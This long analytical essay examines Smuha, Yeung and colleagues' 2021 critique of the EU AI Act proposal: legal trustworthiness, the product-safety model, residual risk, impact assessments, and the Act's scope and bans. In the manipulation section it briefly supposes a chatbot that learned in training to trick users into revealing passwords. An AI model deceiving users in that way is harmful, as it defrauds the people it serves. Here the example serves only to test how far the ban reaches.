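# "Legally Trustworthy AI": Smuha, Yeung and colleagues' critique of the EU AI Act proposal

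## The 2021 proposal and what "legally trustworthy" means

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a proposal for it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Commission had received 304 comments on the proposal by the time the feedback period closed on 6 August 2021, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

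One of them came from the Legal, Ethical & Accountable Digital Society (LEADS) Lab at the University of Birmingham. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) argued that a law on AI must protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and that the proposal did not adequately protect any of them. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination, most of which a state may limit only by law and only where necessary and proportionate. Of the seven authors, Nathalie Smuha was a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium and a visitor at Birmingham, and Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, headed the lab. Emma Ahmed-Rengers, Adam Harkens, Wenlong Li, James MacLaren and Riccardo Piselli were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers there. They dated their text 5 August, a day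 before the deadline. The campaign network European Digital Rights, or EDRi (2021), had raised similar concerns about rights in its reply two days earlier.

### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

The phrase "trustworthy AI" comes from earlier EU policy. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from industry, universities and civil society, and asked it to write voluntary ethics guidelines for companies. Smuha coordinated the group. Under the guidelines, published in April 2019, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful (complies with all applicable laws), ethical (adheres to ethical principles) and robust, both technically and in its social setting.

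"Lawful" became a separate component only late in the drafting. Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the December 2018 draft had two components, one of which combined legal obligations, fundamental rights and ethical principles. The draft received more than 500 comments. Many commenters complained that the experts had confused law with ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to prevent binding rules. A small legal task force then separated law from ethics throughout the text. But the group did not elaborate on the lawful component, because its mandate for the guidelines covered only non-binding guidance. In a second report, in June 2019, the experts called the missing component "equally crucial" and asked the EU to consider binding rules.

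The Commission sketched such rules in a White Paper of February 2020. It separated high-risk AI systems from the rest and suggested that providers check the high-risk ones before sale, much as manufacturers check toys, radio equipment and fertilisers. In their chapter *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), Smuha and Yeung trace the proposal's whole approach to the White Paper, and complain that the Commission had by then largely overlooked the experts' advice to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

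### How the proposal worked

In its proposal, the Commission kept the idea of grading AI by risk and added more grades. It banned a short list of practices that it judged unacceptable, including some forms of manipulation and social scoring. Providers could sell systems in the next grade, high-risk, only after meeting a set of requirements. Some of these systems were safety components of products that already needed an outside inspection, such as certain machinery and medical devices. The proposal listed others in an annex because they could harm people's rights. Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, mention systems for checking creditworthiness, marking exams, recruiting staff and assessing asylum applications. For a third group, which included chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, the main duty was to tell people what they were dealing with. All other AI systems,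 which the Commission estimated were the vast majority, carried no new duties, although providers could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

For the high-risk tier, the Commission borrowed the New Legislative Framework, the method the EU uses for goods. Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it to employers across the EU. In the proposal, the company is the "provider" and the employer is the "user" (in the 2024 Act, the "deployer").

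The company must first meet what product lawyers call essential requirements, which the legislation states in general terms. It must use high-quality data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give employers proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security. It must also run a risk management system to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

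The legislation gives no figure for how accurate an AI system must be. Standards bodies fill in such details by writing harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A company may ignore these standards and find its own technical solution, but it has a strong reason to follow them, because the authorities presume that a company that does so has met the corresponding requirements.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the software meets the requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body carries it out. The Commission let providers do it themselves for nearly all the systems in the annex, including the ranking software, but not for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. It reasoned that the sector was young and innovative, and that few people yet knew how to audit an AI system. Once the company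 is satisfied, it declares that its software conforms, applies the CE mark, enters the software in a public EU database and starts selling. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But nobody outside the company has to decide before the sale whether ranking people in this way is a justified interference with their rights.

Smuha and colleagues welcomed much of this. They were glad above all that the Commission wanted binding law enforced by public authorities, and had accepted that voluntary self-regulation protects people too little. They thought the new tiers improved on the White Paper's two classes. They took the bans, which were also new, as an acknowledgement that some uses of AI are by definition incompatible with fundamental rights. They approved of the database, as a resource for citizens, campaigners and regulators,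 and of compulsory logging, which gives enforcers records to use. They also liked the rule that a user who turned a system to a new purpose would take on the provider's duties. Some of their praise was qualified, and they wanted, for example, broader bans and a fuller database.

Smuha and colleagues measured the draft against a standard they had constructed themselves, so their verdict that it "fails" depends on how sound that standard is. The verdict does not mean that a court would annul the proposal, because they offered no doctrinal analysis, which would have tested the draft against the internal requirements of EU law. They granted that some of their amendments might go beyond the proposal's legal basis, which was mainly the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and asked the Commission to put those amendments into another law if necessary.

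### The definition and its three pillars

The Expert Group had explained "lawful" as compliance with all applicable laws. Smuha and colleagues think this definition is too weak. They argue that because the Commission answered the call for lawful AI with a new regulation, "lawful" cannot just mean obeying existing rules. This inference is a little hasty, because a legislature can add rules without changing what compliance means, as when it closes a gap in the tax code. The Expert Group's second report supports their view better. In it, the experts wrote that trustworthy AI needs an "appropriate" regulatory framework, and explained that such a framework ensures respect for fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy.

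Smuha, Yeung and colleagues define legal trustworthiness at two levels. The legal framework that governs an AI system must promote fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and the system itself must not damage them.

The first condition separates legal trustworthiness from legal compliance. For example, the proposal's annex listed systems meant to detect people's emotions at borders as high-risk, so a provider that met the requirements could lawfully put one on the market. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues regard emotion recognition as pseudoscience, and as highly intrusive even if it worked. By their definition, such a system would comply with the law but still not be legally trustworthy, because the law itself was inadequate.

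A company can adopt ethical guidelines and later drop them, and the people affected have no recourse. Law, by contrast, is backed by authorities that gather information and independent tribunals where people with standing can bring a claim. Violators can be ordered to stop, pay a penalty or compensate the victim. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues are referring to this enforcement when they write that the lawful component gives trustworthiness "teeth". Law does not make ethics redundant. In 2019 Smuha had described both as necessary and neither as sufficient, and had defended the guidelines against critics who wanted them to do what legislation does.

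The three values come from the Expert Group's documents, which in turn draw on the EU's founding values as set out in its treaties. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues call them pillars and assign each one a function that law must perform.

Protecting fundamental rights goes together with allocating responsibility for harms and wrongs. The law must hold people responsible for the injuries they cause and the rights they violate, and it must state their duties publicly in advance so that they can adjust their conduct. AI complicates this because people may not know that a system has affected them. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues cite Clearview AI, an American company that gathered three billion facial images from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites. Police forces have used its database.

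The rule of law requires law that is coherent and enforceable. Victims need independent courts and effective remedies, and may also need a public authority with powers to investigate and prosecute. The rules must also be clear and consistent with the rest of the law, because nobody can follow rules that contradict one another.

Finally, democracy requires transparency, accountability and participation. The public should have a say in the rules before and after they are adopted, and individuals should be able to learn about, understand and contest the systems that help make significant decisions about them. When the ranking software rejects an applicant, the first pillar concerns who is answerable to her, the second whether she can do anything about it, and the third whether she finds out.

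The pillars overlap. Redress for victims appears under both of the first two, and the paper's summary mentions transparency under the rule of law as well as under democracy. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues admit that the pillars are closely entwined, and the overlap matters little. The lack of a threshold matters more. They say that responsibility must be "appropriately" allocated, enforcement "effective" and participation "meaningful", but not how much of each would be enough. Their framework is therefore better for sorting complaints about a draft than for deciding whether an amended draft meets the standard.

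Later scholars may have used the criticism more than the concept of legal trustworthiness. Smuha still measures the finished Act against the same three values in the 2025 chapter. But Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) cites the response only in passing, among works on the Act's ethical and legal problems, and relies on a different idea of trustworthiness. In Ferrario's account, a system deserves trust if it meets the commitments that go with its intended function, such as those on accuracy or fairness, regardless of the quality of the law around it.

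### Can good law let a damaging system through?

Smuha, Yeung and colleagues write that the second level is "conditional" on the first, because a legal framework that adequately protects the three values will not allow systems that harm them to exist without due precautions and protections.

On one reading, no damaging system can get past an adequate law because a law counts as adequate only if it keeps damaging systems out. The claim is then true by the definition of "adequate", and we learn nothing about AI from it.

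If adequacy instead depends on what the law provides, the claim is false, because people and governments break good laws. In *Protecting the public from 'lawless AI'*, Green reports Yeung's later argument that state bodies routinely use tools such as facial recognition without proper regard for the laws that bind them, and that some profess to comply with legal safeguards while essentially ignoring them. Yeung calls this "rule of law gaslighting".

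Smuha, Yeung and colleagues could answer that enforcement is part of their second pillar, so a law that officials can safely ignore was never adequate. That is a fair reply where evasion is systematic, but it does not cover the ordinary case in which a provider hides a defect, or a competent regulator misses one, under a law as good as anyone could reasonably ask for. One undetected discriminatory hiring tool is weak evidence that a country's discrimination law is inadequate, though hundreds of them, year after year, would be stronger evidence.

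It is also unclear what counts as damage. If the police, with a court's permission, scan every face in a railway station to find an abducted child, they intrude on the privacy of everyone who walks past. Yet Smuha, Yeung and colleagues accept that police use of such technology might in principle be justifiable. If every intrusion is damage, good law will knowingly permit systems that fail the second condition, and the two levels will no longer match. A more charitable reading is that the condition rules out only unjustified interferences, and the phrase about due precautions suggests that this is roughly what they meant.

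The definition also has an odd consequence. A harmless spam filter in a country with inadequate AI law fails the first condition, so it is not legally trustworthy however well it works. One could defend this on the grounds that the people who rely on the filter are safe only by luck, without adequate legal protection. The Expert Group had given a similar answer to critics who objected that trust makes sense only between people. In the revised guidelines, trustworthiness concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself.

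One can still make the weaker claim that good law makes damaging systems rarer and gives their victims a way to seek redress, and that the law is at fault when it openly permits a system that violates rights. This claim is enough for Smuha, Yeung and colleagues' case against the proposal. They point out that, outside the short list of bans, a provider could put into use a system that interfered with fundamental rights, so long as the provider met the requirements for high-risk systems and had certified its own risk management.

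## Why the authors reject product safety as a model for fundamental rights

Smuha and colleagues blame this gap on the product-safety approach, which the Commission borrowed from the law on goods. Under that approach, a kettle that scalds very few people may be safe enough to sell. Fundamental rights law requires anyone who interferes with a person's right to show that they were entitled to do so, and a police search does not meet that requirement just because most searches hurt nobody.

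Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An interference with a fundamental right is justified only if it has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose, and is necessary and proportionate.
2. Whoever interferes must show that these conditions hold.
3. An independent body, such as a court, decides whether they have shown it.
4. Under the proposal, the provider decides whether the risk that its system poses to rights is acceptable, in most cases without any outside check before the sale.
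5. So a provider can comply with the proposal although nobody has established that its system respects rights.

The conclusion is modest. A compliant system may respect everyone's rights, but its compliance does not show that it does.

Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for a justified interference. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, so that officials cannot invent their own powers. It must serve the general interest or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary, which roughly means that no gentler measure would do, and proportionate, which means that the benefit must be worth the intrusion. Even a proportionate limit must leave the "essence" of the right intact, as an Irish research centre points out in the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025). A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions.

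Smuha and colleagues insist that rights are not mere interests to be balanced against other interests. A cost-benefit analysis weighs a right against a commercial gain on equal terms. Proportionality under the Charter also involves balancing, but the right prevails unless those who want to limit it can justify doing so. The objection to cost-benefit analysis is therefore consistent with their complaint that the proposal hides the need to balance one right against another. The Commission had promised to regulate "without unduly constraining or hindering technological development", and Smuha and colleagues want the burden of justification reversed.

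The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody knows whether scanning faces in shopping streets reduces crime, the police lose a fundamental rights challenge because they have not shown that they need to do it. Under the product safety model, an equally uncertain provider can record the risk, call it acceptable and go ahead.

The requirement of an independent decision does not by itself mean that an outsider must approve every AI system before sale to satisfy fundamental rights law. Courts usually review interferences after someone complains. An official who refuses a permit, or an officer who disperses a crowd, makes the first judgement of proportionality alone. But people cannot complain about a system if they do not know it has affected them, which is a good reason to check some systems earlier.

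Article 9 of the proposal required the provider to take measures until the residual risk to health, safety and fundamental rights "is judged acceptable". The Commission did not specify who would make that judgement. Since the provider runs the process, Smuha and colleagues conclude that the company that wants to sell the system would decide. That company would also decide which tests were "suitable" and which thresholds "appropriate". It had to tell the user about the residual risks, but it did not have to consult the people who would bear them. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that assesses the impact of its data processing to seek the views of those affected "where appropriate".

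In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise the reliance on acceptable risk for a different reason. The Commission believed that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, and it expected conformity assessments to make high-risk systems trustworthy. Laux and colleagues object that this conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. People exposed to a risk may have sound reasons not to trust the engineer who called it acceptable, even if the engineer had sound reasons for doing so.

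### A reoffending score for teenagers

Smuha and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which teenagers will reoffend, in order to find those who need more intensive therapy. In practice, the scores also come to affect whether the teenagers get public benefits and whether schools and training colleges admit them, although no court has convicted them of a crime. Smuha and colleagues present the case as a series of questions and do not work through it, but it is worth working through.

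Suppose a company builds the system for a youth service. It records the intended purpose, selecting teenagers for therapy, and lists the harms the score could cause. The system might overlook a teenager who needs help, flag one who does not, or make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. The company estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. It then collects better data, requires a social worker to confirm each score, and tests again, and false alarms fall from, say, 50 in every 1,000 teenagers to 20. A false alarm leads to unnecessary therapy, so the company judges the residual risk acceptable, reports it in the instructions and applies the CE mark.

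The company must also consider foreseeable misuse. It might guess that other offices will want the scores, and warn in the instructions against using them for benefits or admissions. If the benefits office uses them anyway, it is unclear whether this is misuse, because the office is still using the system to assess the risk of reoffending. If this counts as a new purpose, the office takes on the provider's duties and usually does its own assessment of the system.

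Suppose one of the teenagers takes the benefits office to court. The judge first asks whether any law lets the office cut benefits based on a therapy score. If none does, the teenager wins, whether there are 20 false alarms in 1,000 or none. If there is such a law, the office must name its aim. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, but it is hard to see how taking money away from a struggling teenager serves it. The office must then show that gentler measures, such as offering therapy to everyone who asks, would not achieve that aim. Finally, the judge weighs what the teenagers lose, including their privacy, the presumption of innocence and the special rights of children, against what the office gains.

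The company and the court can reach different answers because the company counted errors, while the court examines what an authority did with the scores. Even an accurate score is no defence, because a teenager who is likely to commit a crime still has not committed one.

The two methods will often give the same result. A score that is far less accurate for one ethnic group than for another should fail both. The Charter test can even be more lenient, since a rather inaccurate score might pass if it led only to an offer of voluntary therapy.

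The company might also have built the score on arrest records. Smuha and colleagues point out that the proposal did not seem to stop public authorities from treating arrests as a measure of crimes committed, even though some people who are arrested are never charged and many crimes lead to no arrest. The provider had to state such an assumption, but not to show that it was reasonable.

The example also shows a weakness in their remedy. They want the provider to argue in plain language, subject to independent review, that any interference with rights is necessary and proportionate. But in the example it is the benefits office that cuts people's benefits, and the company cannot know which laws the office acts under or what alternatives it has. If whoever interferes with rights must justify doing so, the deployer should provide most of the justification. Smuha and colleagues themselves doubt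 that the average provider has the expertise for such judgements.

### Can anyone measure a risk to a right?

In the Act, as in engineering, "risk" means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Smuha and Yeung argue in their 2025 chapter that this definition suits chemicals and machinery, whose dangers people can observe and measure. Fundamental rights, they write, are "political constructs". Whether someone has violated a right depends on its scope and on the circumstances, so Smuha and Yeung seriously doubt that anyone can turn rights into general technical standards with precise metrics. Yet the rules of CENELEC, one of the bodies that write the harmonised standards, demand "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods".

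Smuha, Yeung and colleagues are right that no number can settle whether an interference with a right is justified, but numbers can still be good evidence. Courts look at statistics in discrimination cases, and any judge who examined the reoffending score would want to know how often it was wrong.

Safety law is also less neutral than the contrast suggests. An engineer can measure how often a car's brakes fail, but not how many deaths the convenience of driving justifies. That is a value judgement, and the EU has long let manufacturers make smaller ones of the same kind. Smuha and Yeung's partial answer is that the provider's idea of an acceptable risk may differ greatly from that of the people who bear it, but this is also true of ordinary products such as kettles. A better answer is that for rights, the law already sets out how to make the judgement and gives courts the final decision.

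Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, deny that risk and rights are at odds. On their reading, the whole system of risk tiers is a balancing exercise in which the legislature first weighed the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the AI system, and then weighed the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. For example, they note that the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is just as serious in the excepted cases, but the purpose is more important.

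This is a plausible account of how a legislature sorts whole classes of systems, although Smuha and colleagues complained that the Commission gave no evidence that the systems on its high-risk list were necessary and proportionate. It works less well for a single system. A parliament can decide that software for allocating benefits is worth permitting in general, but when parliament passes the law, nobody has the facts needed to decide whether a particular office may use a particular score against a group of teenagers.

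Gasiola and colleagues also concede much to the critics. The Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk, and the word "probability" is ambiguous until someone defines the event. In the example above, the chance that the score wrongly flags a given teenager is 2%, but the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 1,000 is practically 100%. Gasiola and colleagues favour a method that puts severity first. They warn that if providers and deployers choose the method themselves, they may engage in "risk hacking", which means measuring risk in a way that puts a system in a lower tier with less strict rules. This resembles the 2021 complaint about the provider's discretion.

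### What the EU had the power to do

A more practical objection is that the Commission had little choice. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to pass a code of fundamental rights. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market, and Article 16, which covers personal data. Smuha and colleagues call this an "uneasy marriage" that cannot protect people against every kind of interference. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* raises a similar worry, that measures to protect any right other than privacy will have to be balanced against the free movement of AI systems.

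This explains why the Commission started from product law, but does not show that it had to stop there. The Act rests on the same two articles as the proposal, yet the legislature added an assessment of fundamental rights. Such additions may carry a legal risk. Smuha and Yeung think it is uncertain whether the two articles are sufficient for rules about the public sector or for aims unrelated to the market, and they warn that someone could ask the EU's courts to annul parts of the Act.

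The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, has no internal market to harmonise and could take a different approach. Its 2024 convention on AI obliges the states that join it to keep the use of AI consistent with the same three values, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not involve conformity assessments or CE marks. But it binds states rather than providers, gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and also requires them to assess and manage risks.

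Defenders of the Act can also argue that it was never meant to do everything, since the Charter, the GDPR and the courts all continue to apply. A benefits office that uses a CE-marked system must still respect people's rights. On this view, the Act adds some engineering discipline to existing rights law. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the residual-risk test as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights", and recommends understanding the Act on its own institutional terms.

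This objection is strong when the deployer is a public authority but weaker when it is a private company, because the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states. It largely does not bind an employer who buys ranking software, although the EU's Court of Justice has applied a few Charter rights, such as non-discrimination, between private parties. Smuha and colleagues therefore wanted companies to have a direct duty to respect fundamental rights when they put AI systems into service. The Act contains no such general duty. Member states cannot easily make up for its absence, because the Act aims at full harmonisation and, as Smuha and Yeung point out, national laws in principle cannot fill its gaps.

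Even so, Smuha and Yeung's position is fairly close to the objection. They expect the GDPR, the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights to become more important as organisations hand more tasks to AI. If those laws provide most of the protection, the product-safety approach does not displace rights. The remaining complaint is that it adds too little protection, and that people may mistake a CE mark for proof that somebody has checked the system.

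Almada and Petit (2025) make a more cautious criticism in *The EU AI Act*. They describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. This claim is easier to defend than the view that product safety is the wrong model altogether, and it is a reason to examine what the legislature did to make the two traditions fit. In an earlier working paper, Almada and Petit (2022) listed a mismatch between means and ends among the draft's problems and proposed adjustments to the text.

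### The residual-risk test stays and an impact assessment arrives

The legislature kept the residual-risk test in Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to take measures until the residual risk is "judged acceptable". For most systems in the annex, providers still make that judgement themselves.

The legislature also limited the risks a provider must consider to those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Smuha and Yeung see two ways to read this. A provider might be free to ignore any risk it cannot reduce, or, as the Act's purpose suggests, a risk that is both unacceptable and impossible to reduce might keep the system off the market. The choice between these readings matters for cases like the reoffending score, because no change to the software can stop a benefits office from misusing the score.

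Article 27, which had no equivalent in the proposal, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. In 2023, the European Parliament had pressed for such an assessment for high-risk systems generally. The final text requires it only of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies such as banks and insurers that use AI to check creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the assessment will be mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems, whereas the post on the Oxford Law Blogs describes a narrow class. For the private sector, "narrow" is more accurate, since an ordinary employer who uses ranking software does not have to do an assessment.

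The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, using a template from the Commission's AI Office.

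The duty to carry out the assessment falls on the organisation that interferes with people's rights, which improves on what Smuha and colleagues had asked for. The benefits office would have to state in writing that it uses a reoffending score to decide on benefits, and name teenagers as a group at risk. But it could complete every part of the assessment without explaining why less intrusive measures would not be enough, or why the gain justifies the intrusion. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them before the office starts using the score. Smuha and Yeung expect the exercise to become box-ticking, because the Act also provides for an automated tool to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner".

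The GDPR comes closer to requiring the justification that Smuha, Yeung and colleagues wanted. An organisation whose data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. If a deployer has already done this assessment, the one required by Article 27 of the AI Act only has to complement it. The benefits office would therefore probably still have to address necessity, but under data protection law rather than the AI Act.

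Article 27 has not yet been tested. The duty was due to apply from August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024, but the later amendment postponed it to December 2027, along with the other rules for the high-risk systems in the annex.

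## Which AI systems are covered, banned or high-risk: the recommendations and their outcome

The residual-risk test and Article 27 apply only to high-risk systems, so their reach depends on what the law counts as AI, what it bans and what it lists as high-risk. Smuha and colleagues asked for changes to all three. Their requests can be grouped into eleven, of which the legislature granted one in full and four in part, and refused six.

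| What the response asked for | What the Act does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all software in high-risk domains, AI or not | Refused: covers only systems that "infer" their outputs | Art. 3(1) |
| Protect people equally from university and company research, and regulate trials in public | Partly: exempts both kinds of research, but regulates real-world testing | Arts. 2(6), 2(8), 60 |
| Regulate military AI, and treat national security as a high-risk domain | Refused: excludes both | Art. 2(3) |
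| Ban manipulation that is not subliminal, for all harms and all protected groups | Partly: harm must be "significant", and the list of vulnerabilities is shorter | Art. 5(1)(a), (b) |
| Extend the social scoring ban to private companies | Granted | Art. 5(1)(c) |
| Extend the ban on live facial recognition beyond the police | Refused, though the exceptions for the police are narrower | Art. 5(1)(h) |
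| Ban emotion recognition by the police, and list other uses as high-risk | Partly: bans it at work and in education, and lists other uses, including by the police | Art. 5(1)(f), Annex III(1) |
| Ban live biometric categorisation by the police in public, and list other uses | Partly: bans inferring race, religion and some other traits | Art. 5(1)(g), Annex III(1) |
| Let the Commission add new bans | Refused: the Commission only reviews the list | Art. 112(1) |
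| Let the Commission add high-risk domains, and supplement the list with broad risk criteria | Refused | Arts. 6, 7 |
| List place-based crime prediction as high-risk | Refused | Annex III(6) |

The changes that the legislature did make cannot be credited to the response alone. The EU's data protection authorities, for example, had called for a ban on some biometric categorisation in June 2021.

### What counts as AI

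The proposal defined AI as software that uses techniques listed in an annex to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex was headed "Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches" and included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. Smuha and colleagues pointed out that this definition, taken literally, covers nearly all computing, including virtual dice that show a six with a set probability. If the heading instead limits the annex to the kinds of statistics used in AI, the definition is circular, because it defines AI as software that uses AI techniques.

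A court could have avoided the circle by reading the annex literally, which would also have given Smuha and colleagues most of what they wanted. They argued that the technique makes little difference to the people affected. A prediction system in Spain called VioGén rated fourteen women as being at low or non-specific risk before they died in domestic violence incidents in 2014. Such a mistake is equally dangerous whether it comes from machine learning or a fixed formula. Smuha and colleagues therefore suggested an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" covering all software in the high-risk domains. They also considered a law limited to machine learning, which is easier to define, but rejected it because it would leave out too many dangerous systems.

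The legislature moved towards the narrower option. It dropped the annex and modelled its definition on the OECD's. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital says that the definition should not cover software that only executes rules written by people. If one benefits office scores claimants with a formula its staff wrote and another uses a model trained on past cases, only the second office is using AI. The Act therefore does not help a claimant cut off by the first office, even if the second office would have cut off the same person.

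The new definition has some merit. People can read a written rule and argue with it, and requirements for training data make little sense for systems that were never trained. Smuha and colleagues accepted that their broader law might need different logging rules. But the new definition is also unclear in some cases, such as a formula whose weights a statistician once estimated from data.

### Research, the military and the intelligence services

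The proposal did not make clear whether it applied to academic research. Smuha and colleagues wanted people to have the same protection whether the researchers worked at a university or a company. They also feared that a company could release a high-risk or banned system in public and call it an experiment.

Article 2 of the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system goes on the market. These exemptions apply to universities and companies alike, but the response proposed a different kind of equal treatment. Smuha and Yeung object that many harmful research projects never come before a university ethics committee.

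The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Before testing a high-risk system from the annex on the public, a provider must submit a plan to the national authority, which generally counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The provider must also normally get the participants' informed consent. These rules close most of the loophole for ranking software, but not for Smuha and colleagues' example of self-driving cars on public roads, because the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires member states that allow real-world tests of AI in such products to adopt detailed rules for those tests.

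The proposal contradicted itself on military AI. One article excluded every system developed or used exclusively for military purposes, while a recital excluded only uses under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The difference mattered because the European Defence Fund, which pays for military AI, including work on a drone that can carry weapons, has a legal basis outside that policy. Smuha and colleagues asked the Commission to resolve the contradiction and to regulate military AI as far as the EU's powers allowed, in another law if necessary. The legislature resolved it by excluding all AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

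The proposal did not mention national security. Smuha and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency whose language model scans social media for extremist content. The model flags someone's post, the agency puts that person on a watchlist, and the police receive the list, start watching the person and may arrest them. Smuha and colleagues wanted the law to treat such tools as high-risk, and to count intelligence agencies as law enforcement so that the ban on live facial recognition would apply to them.

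The Act now clearly gives the post's author no protection from the agency's tool. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the exclusion also applies to the bans. The legislature excluded national security because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act applies to the police if they run the same tool themselves to find suspects, but probably not if they only receive the agency's watchlist, even though the author may end up under the same surveillance.

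### Manipulation and social scoring

The first bans took effect in February 2025. About a year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The fullest guide to their meaning is therefore the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*.

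The proposal banned harmful "subliminal techniques", which usually means stimuli too faint or too brief to notice. Smuha and colleagues objected that an AI system can also manipulate people through things they do notice. A chatbot might learn to trick users into revealing their passwords, although they can read every word it produces. The Act accordingly adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban.

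If a fraudster built the chatbot to steal passwords, the ban now covers it. The case is less clear if the chatbot learned to do this in training without anyone intending it. Under a recital, the provider need not intend the harm, but the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation.

The proposal also counted only physical and psychological harm. Smuha and colleagues wanted the ban to cover every kind of harm, any interference with fundamental rights, and perhaps damage to groups and to the EU's values. The Act covers harm of any kind, to a person or a group, and the Commission's guidelines expressly include financial harm. But the harm must be "significant", which the proposal did not require. If a chatbot cheats a million people out of two euros each, the harm to each person is small, so a prosecutor would have to argue that they count as a group. Disinformation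 that damages democracy without significantly harming any identifiable person is probably outside the ban.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The proposal mentioned only age and disability, and Smuha and colleagues wanted to include every characteristic protected by the Charter's non-discrimination article, such as race, sex and religion. The legislature added only a person's "specific social or economic situation". The choice is defensible because the ban concerns exploitation rather than discrimination. Deep debt makes someone easier to exploit, but their sex alone usually does not.

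The legislature granted only one request in full, which was to extend the ban on social scoring to private actors. The proposal banned it only for public authorities and those acting on their behalf, while the Act bans it for everyone. One of the Commission's examples of banned scoring is an insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set the price of life insurance. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A bank may still, for example, refuse a loan to someone who did not repay their last one.

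### Facial recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categories

Smuha and colleagues wrote that the proposal's ban on live facial recognition "barely deserves its title". The ban applied only to law enforcement in public places, and the police could still use the technology to search for victims, prevent imminent threats and look for suspects in a long list of crimes. The European Parliament later tried to remove the exceptions, but they returned in the final negotiations.

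The Act does narrow the exception for suspects. The proposal covered 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Act covers 16 with a maximum of at least four. The police also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which they can seek afterwards in an emergency.

The objection about infrastructure applies even to narrower exceptions. To find an abducted child quickly, the police need facial recognition cameras to be in place already, and once a city has these, officials may be tempted to use them for other purposes. People who cannot tell whether the system is on may also stay away from protests. In 2025, Smuha and Yeung repeat the worry about misuse. But since Smuha and colleagues accept that some searches might be justified, they cannot object to all such equipment. They would have to say what kind is acceptable, perhaps mobile cameras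 that the police set up for one search and then remove.

They also complained that the proposal treated the police more strictly than companies without explaining why. A partial explanation is that the GDPR already prohibits companies from identifying people by their faces unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, whereas the police follow a separate, more permissive data protection law. The ban thus adds protection where existing law gave less. This difference in the law does not explain why the legislature left out public bodies such as migration authorities, which can also coerce people.

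On emotion recognition, the legislature did almost the reverse of what the response had asked. Smuha and colleagues wanted to ban its use by the police and other coercive authorities, and to classify its use by anyone else as at least high-risk. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and allows the police to use it as a high-risk system. On the Commission's reading, a call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees' voices.

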